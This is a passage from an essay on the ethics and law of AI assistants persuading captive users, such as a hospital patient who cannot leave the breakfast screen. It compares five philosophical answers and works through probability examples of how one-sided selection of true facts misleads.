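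The protection also depends on the user asking. Dorothy has never heard of free home visits, so she has no reason to ask about them, and the assistant never has to refuse. A refusal helps people who already know roughly what they are missing, and those who depend most on a single source are less likely to know.

An institution could fix part of this by having the assistant name a source the person can reach whenever it refuses. Dorothy's assistant could say, "I can't advise on care at home, but I can call the community physiotherapy team for you now." The hospital would have to arrange the call, since no developer can do that for it. It would also help if the hospital had to tell the developer that its users had no other source, since a model can't adjust to a condition it has no information about.

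None of the laws or company rules described here treats being unable to switch the system off as a separate condition. An amendment adding it to Article 5 would be easy to draft. Point (b), which protects people who are vulnerable because of age or disability, could also protect people who have no other practical source of information. Dorothy and Luis would then clearly qualify. But they would still have to show that significant harm was reasonably likely, and the true but one-sided message would still not be prohibited.

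EU consumer law prohibits misleading commercial practices without requiring significant harm. But it protects people as customers, and a prison that assigns Luis to a course isn't selling him anything. Marta therefore has a better legal claim over a misleading advertisement on a phone she can put away than Luis has over a misleading list of courses.

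## Five answers to what the system may say

The law would probably allow most of the messages Dorothy's hospital wants to send her, but that doesn't settle whether it should send them. Philosophers and lawyers have given five main answers, most of them developed for other settings such as social media, courtrooms and science communication. Dorothy's case is a good test of these answers because it lacks the features that would make persuasion obviously wrong. The rehabilitation programme may well be good for her, and the assistant doesn't lie to her. But she has refused the programme and can't get away from the screen.

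### Let the listener decide

The law professor James Grimmelmann wants free-speech law to match willing speakers with willing listeners. When the two disagree, he gives more weight to the listeners' choices, according to *Pluralism and Listeners' Choices Online* (Chen, 2025). He was writing about online media, where there is far more speech than anyone has time for. If the hospital followed the same principle, the assistant would argue for the programme only when Dorothy asked it to, and her refusal would stand until she reopened the subject. Bhagwat's right to refuse one-to-one speech is less strict, because he would let a refusal expire.

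The main difficulty is that people can't ask about something they have never heard of. An assistant that waited for Dorothy's questions might never mention the programme, let alone the free home visits. But Grimmelmann's principle can allow for this if the assistant describes every option once and then waits to be asked. New facts would also justify raising the programme again. If an X-ray in the third week shows that her pelvis is healing slowly, her doctor should tell her, because she decided without knowing this.

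A system can also prompt the requests it is supposed to wait for. Suppose the assistant ends every breakfast order with "Would you like to know why most patients choose the programme?", and one morning Dorothy taps yes. *Knowledge Isn't Power* (2025), which is about social robots, argues that when a system has funnelled someone towards a decision, no amount of information makes her consent meaningful. Taken strictly, this would invalidate much ordinary consent, since somebody nearly always arranges the options. Dorothy's case needs only a narrower rule that her request doesn't count if the assistant prompted it.

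### Persuade her for her own good

Bondy (2024) describes *epistemic paternalism* as, roughly, interfering in other people's inquiries for their own epistemic benefit, so that they end up with more accurate beliefs. *Is Rational Manipulation Permissible?* (Breakey 2023) traces the idea to the philosopher Alvin Goldman, who discussed the rules of evidence in court. Judges often keep a defendant's past misconduct from jurors, who might give it too much weight. The philosopher Stephen John applies similar reasoning to climate science. He thinks a scientist may be justified in giving a policymaker a single, falsely precise estimate if a more honest one would lead the policymaker to ignore a well-established conclusion.

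Suppose the hospital has a letter from a patient who broke her pelvis, went straight home and was gardening two months later. The letter is true but unrepresentative. The assistant leaves it out because one vivid story might influence Dorothy more than the results of 400 other patients. If it would, leaving it out will probably give her a more accurate picture of her chances.

Critics object that a more accurate picture is not all that matters. Cholbi argues in *Paternalism and our Rational Powers* that paternalists wrong people by substituting their own judgement about which ends to pursue, or how to pursue them. Medical evidence can't settle whether a better chance of walking unaided is worth three more weeks away from home for Dorothy. Breakey adds that people who manage others' beliefs have the same biases as everyone else and tend to overrate their own judgement. The hospital also has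 an interest in filling its places. A belief formed this way is also easily shaken. If Dorothy later meets the gardener, she will have no answer ready, and she may stop trusting the hospital about her painkillers too.

Paternalists can meet part of this objection by being open. Jurors know that judges exclude some evidence, and the assistant could likewise tell Dorothy, "I leave out individual patients' stories because they are a poor guide, but you can ask for them."

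Paternalism is easier to defend when someone can't make the decision herself. Carers have to judge what is in Irene's best interests, even though Dworkin and Dresser would give them different advice. Dorothy can decide for herself, as long as the hospital asks her in the morning.

### Allow any honest argument

Many people would say that the hospital may try to persuade Dorothy as much as it likes, as long as it is honest. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) contrasts manipulation with rational persuasion, which lets people authentically endorse their new beliefs. On this view it doesn't matter whether Dorothy can leave, because a good argument lets her make the decision either way. Galley (2026) argues in *The Ethics of Persuasion* that trying to change people's minds with reasons is an essential way of recognising them as rational agents. His subject is moral questions, but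 the point applies here too. If the hospital debated the evidence with a young engineer in the next bed and gave Dorothy only a cheerful leaflet, she could reasonably feel insulted.

The best objection is that people can't always separate an argument from the person making it. McKenna (2025), in *The Ethics and Epistemology of Persuasion*, describes a patient called Craig who has a chronic condition and whose doctor is enthusiastic about a device for treating it. The doctor spends a long time giving Craig good reasons to use it. He can't say much about the drawbacks, because he has never lived with the condition. He also controls which treatments Craig can get. McKenna thinks that pressing these arguments on Craig disrespects his autonomy, even though it would be rational for him to accept them. The example builds on the philosopher George Tsai's argument that giving reasons can be insulting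 and intrusive when it comes from distrust of the other person's ability to weigh them.

Others reply that this makes ordinary advice look suspect. *Paternalistic persuasion* accepts that giving someone arguments without manipulating them is not paternalistic, and calls this convincing rather than persuading. That seems right about a single conversation, since Craig would be worse off if his doctor kept his opinion to himself. The doctor could remove most of the pressure by making his case once, telling Craig that refusing will not affect his other treatment, and leaving him to think. But this defence of advice depends on timing, repetition and power as well as honesty, and an assistant that makes its case again every morning does badly on the first three.

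*The Epistemic Costs of Super-Persuasive AI* predicts that AI will become far more persuasive than people within our lifetimes, and may not be reliably truthful. If an assistant could argue Dorothy into or out of the programme with equal ease, being convinced would give her very little evidence about which choice was better.

### Five true facts out of ten

A speaker who says only true things can still mislead by choosing which ones to say. Suppose Dorothy wonders whether the programme would leave her walking better in six months than the home visits would, and starts with even odds (1:1). The hospital knows ten relevant facts. Five favour the programme and should each double her odds, while the other five favour going home and should each halve them. Learning one fact doesn't change how much another should shift her odds.

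If the assistant gives her all ten, her odds become

1 × 2⁵ × (½)⁵ = 1,

which is where she started. If it gives her only the five that favour the programme, they become 2⁵ = 32, or 32:1. She is now about 97 per cent sure of something that the full evidence leaves completely open. She has made no mistake in her reasoning, except that she didn't suspect anyone of selecting the facts.

Exit does matter here, because someone who can leave can look for the facts she wasn't given. The woman recovering at home with the same fracture might read the same five facts, search for an hour and find three of the others. Her odds would then fall from 32:1 to 4:1, while Dorothy's would stay at 32:1 until somebody told her more.

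Suspicion would help Dorothy, but not enough. Suppose each fact has a two-thirds chance of favouring the programme if the programme is better, and a one-third chance if it isn't. Suppose Dorothy also knows that there are ten facts, and that the hospital will show her five favourable ones whenever it has at least five. It would have that many about 92 per cent of the time if the programme were better, and about 21 per cent of the time if it weren't. Seeing five favourable facts should therefore raise her odds only to about 4.3:1. But she can't work this out without knowing how many facts there were and how the hospital chose among them, and only the hospital can tell her.

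Breakey calls this kind of selection *rational manipulation*. The persuader sincerely believes the conclusion but withholds a true fact for fear that it will mislead the listener, who has no compelling reason to expect the omission. Breakey accepts that nobody can mention everything in a short conversation, but this doesn't excuse the omission when the conversation is long or repeated. Mitchell (2024), in *A Too Intimate Internet*, makes a similar point about a politician who shows each voter only the honest arguments likely to work on that voter. The politician can't plead lack of space, because he could have used the same number of advertisements to present all his arguments. Dorothy's hospital can't plead lack of time either, because it has 28 breakfasts in which to present the facts.

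Defenders of honest persuasion would do better to concede that one-sided selection isn't honest. They could say instead that listeners are responsible for finding the other side themselves, but that is a poor defence even for people who can leave, since they may not know that anything is missing. Under Anthropic's guidance for Claude, reproduced in *Constitutional adapters* (2026), the model should volunteer information that it reasonably concludes the user would want. An assistant with such a duty would normally give Dorothy all ten facts. But someone still has to judge what she would want to know, and on her ward the hospital makes that judgement.

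### Give her someone else to ask

Some philosophers object to Dorothy depending on the hospital's judgement at all, however good that judgement is. In *Domination and Subordination*, Pettit (2026) holds that people suffer *domination* when someone else has the power to interfere in their choices more or less at will, even if that power is never used. Interference includes removing an option, attaching a penalty to it or misrepresenting it. His example is an employer who could fire a worker for speaking out at election time but decides not to, so that the worker can speak, but only with the employer's permission.

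In *Digital Domination*, Hamilton (2025) applies this idea to algorithms. He quotes Pettit's remark that freedom requires open doors and "no doorkeeper who can close a door" with almost no difficulty or penalty. By this standard, Dorothy has a complaint even if the assistant gives her all ten facts today, because the managers could change its instructions tonight and she would have no way to find out or stop them.

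In *Sophistry on Steroids?*, McKenna worries about who controls the supply of arguments. People get most of the arguments they consider from others, so they need a supply that represents the different sides fairly. AI makes arguments very cheap to produce, but few companies can afford to build the most capable systems. Those companies could come to determine which arguments people encounter, even if they mean well. Dorothy's ward already has only one supplier.

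The remedy is to give her other sources of information, such as a newspaper and a direct line to the community physiotherapists, and someone who can challenge the hospital for her. Most patients detained under England's Mental Health Act already have a right to an independent advocate, who can help them understand their treatment and object to it. Hannah could have one in England, but an ordinary patient like Dorothy usually couldn't. A written policy on fair messages would help less if the managers could rewrite it. Il Sole 24 Ore's *Mind the Economy / Justice 145* quotes Pettit's warning that interference can follow rules and still "remain uncontrolled by you".

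Pettit's view has attracted several objections. Jacob Sparks and Athmeya Jayaram argue that algorithms have no will and therefore can't dominate anyone. But as Hamilton points out, they also accept that an algorithm may carry out its creators' will, so a bank's customers need a way to challenge its automated loan decisions. Dorothy similarly depends on the managers who set the assistant's aims. The philosopher Niko Kolodny thinks the more serious wrong is *subordination*, or being placed below another person in a hierarchy. He thinks an individual can't rank below an organisation, so his account hardly applies to Dorothy and the hospital. That seems to be a reason not to use it here, because her complaint isn't about rank.

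The objection that domination is everywhere is harder to answer. A patient under anaesthetic is at the surgeon's mercy, and a village may have only one doctor. If all such dependence wrongs people, hospitals can hardly avoid wronging their patients. Pettit replies that people need adequate protection, not complete protection. They have enough when they can look one another in the eye without good reason for fear or deference, and social norms can sometimes provide this without laws. Dorothy would fail this test now, because no one has assured her that refusing won't affect her discharge date. If she had an advocate who could obtain and enforce that assurance, she might well pass while still in bed.

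### Make the system loyal to her

A *fiduciary duty* is a legal duty to act loyally for someone who depends on you and can't easily check what you do, such as a lawyer's duty to a client. In 2016, the law professor Jack Balkin proposed that online companies holding a lot of personal information should be *information fiduciaries*, with duties of care, confidentiality and loyalty to their users. They could still make money, but not by betraying the trust they had invited. Dorothy's assistant, for example, would not be allowed to use her daughter's messages to her to work out how to change Dorothy's mind.

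Lina Khan and David Pozen criticised the proposal in a 2019 article, *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries*. Company directors already owe loyalty to the company and its shareholders, and a firm that relies on advertising often profits from what is bad for its users. Khan and Pozen argued that a duty weak enough to be compatible with such a business would change little, and that it might distract governments from reducing the companies' power. Balkin answered that companies must obey the law even when breaking it would earn shareholders more, so a statute could require them to put users first. This answers the objection about conflicting duties better than the one about power, since a company could be loyal to its users and still be a monopoly.

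Courts would also need a way to recognise disloyalty. Chen reports a test Grimmelmann proposed for search engines, under which an engine is disloyal when it shows users results that differ from its own estimate of what they would find relevant. An auditor could adapt this test by asking Dorothy's assistant to rank her options twice, once with the hospital's enrolment target in its instructions and once without. If the home visits drop from first place to third when the auditor adds the target, the assistant is putting the hospital's interests ahead of hers.

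Loyalty does not determine what the assistant should do when Dorothy's wishes and her health conflict. A very loyal assistant might keep nagging her because it wants her to walk again, so she would still need someone else to ask.

### Make no special rule for captive people

Some free-speech scholars defend *unchosen listening*, or hearing things one did not ask to hear. People often don't know what they would find convincing, useful or enjoyable until they come across it. Someone who hears only what she has chosen may hold mistaken beliefs for years and find it harder to understand people who disagree with her. Dorothy arrived at the hospital certain that she would hate a residential programme. An unrequested message might tell her that everyone in the programme has their own room, and she might be glad to have read it.

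Restrictions can also violate the rights of listeners. In *Free to Speak, Not to Listen*, on the Blog of the APA, the philosopher Étienne Brown doubts that chatbots have a moral right to free speech. But their users have a right to seek and receive information, and a government could interfere with that right by limiting what chatbots may tell them. Brown adds that the same right might instead require regulation, such as a rule that chatbots present a range of views on controversial subjects.

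The best argument against a special rule is that captive people lose the most when a system avoids a subject. Suppose a new law makes hospitals liable for persuading patients who can't leave, and the hospital's lawyers respond by barring the assistant from discussing rehabilitation at all. The woman at home can look it up elsewhere, but Dorothy has lost her only source.

However, unchosen speech is valuable largely because it is varied and people can move on from it. Someone crossing a public square may pass five speakers with different opinions, and she can keep walking. Dorothy hears from only one speaker, and by the ninth breakfast nothing it says is new to her. Chen, who defends speakers' interest in reaching people who disagree with them, treats captive audiences as a separate case. Supporters of unchosen listening also tend to accept that repetition or intimidation can turn it into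 coercion.

Opponents of a special rule can reply that ordinary law already prohibits harassment and fraud, but a polite, accurate message about physiotherapy is neither. If Dorothy needs more protection than that, opponents should at least prefer a rule that adds speech over one that removes it. Chen imagines a social media platform that openly shows users some opposing views, whether or not they want to see them, and he worries that a rule favouring listeners' choices might forbid this. The hospital could similarly give the community physiotherapists their own message on the breakfast screen.

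### Can anyone select facts neutrally?

Under most of these answers, somebody has to decide what counts as a fair account of Dorothy's options. In *Believe Me*, restructurednews gives an example from journalism. Two reporters could each write an accurate and comprehensive story about immigration, one from the viewpoint of overstretched city services and the other from the viewpoint of refugees. Checking the facts wouldn't show which story a newspaper should print.

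Giving each side equal space doesn't guarantee neutrality either. Suppose three modest facts favour the programme, each doubling the odds, and one strong fact counts against it, dividing them by eight. All four together leave the odds at 1:1. A screen that gave one fact from each side would look balanced, but it would move Dorothy against the programme, to odds of 2 ÷ 8, or 1:4. To choose fairly, the hospital has to judge how strong each fact is, which is often what people are arguing about.

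McKenna expects such disagreements to continue whatever ethical rules people adopt for persuasive AI. If health officials use a chatbot to promote a new vaccine, people who distrust the vaccine will probably distrust the chatbot too, and will deny that it is balanced. So if neutrality means a selection that nobody could reasonably dispute, it is probably impossible on any subject that matters.

The hospital can still be more neutral or less neutral, and other people can partly check which. One check is to ask whether the hospital would show Dorothy the same page if the programme lost money. Another is to let the people who run the home visits write their own half of the page. If every patient sees the same page, nurses, relatives and journalists can also find what is missing. Unlike a newspaper, which usually publishes one version of a story for everybody to criticise, an assistant can give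 each patient a different version that nobody else sees. The hospital could keep one public page on the options and have the assistant start from it when answering questions.

### Where the five answers agree

All five answers allow the hospital to give Dorothy one honest and complete account of her options. None justifies hiding a paid recommendation in the answer when Marta asks her phone which van to buy. If honesty includes mentioning the alternatives, they also nearly agree about the chatbot that tells Luis about the anger management course but not the plumbing course. They differ mainly on telling Irene that her dead husband is on his way and on the ninth breakfast message. That message is the only one of these cases in which everything is true, complete and open, so each answer's verdict depends on the weight it gives to Dorothy's refusal and her lack of other sources.

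| Answer | Dorothy: first full account of her options | Dorothy: ninth breakfast message | Luis: plumbing course left out | Irene: "Frank is coming after tea" | Marta: hidden paid recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Let the listener decide | Yes | No, she has refused | No, he asked about work in general | No, if her earlier wish for honesty counts | No, she asked for advice |
| Persuade for the person's own good | Yes | Only if it corrects a real mistake | Only with good evidence that the omission helps him | Only as a last resort against serious distress | No, it serves the seller |
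| Allow any honest argument | Yes | Yes | No, if honesty includes known alternatives | No, it is false | No, it hides its purpose |
| Require other sources, an advocate and loyalty | Yes, with someone independent to ring | No, unless she can check it and stop it | No, and he needs an outside source too | No, and someone independent should speak for her | No, it is disloyal |
| Make no special rule | Yes | Yes, unless it amounts to harassment | Yes, unless ordinary law counts it as deception | Ordinary rules on care and capacity decide | No, where advertising law requires a label |
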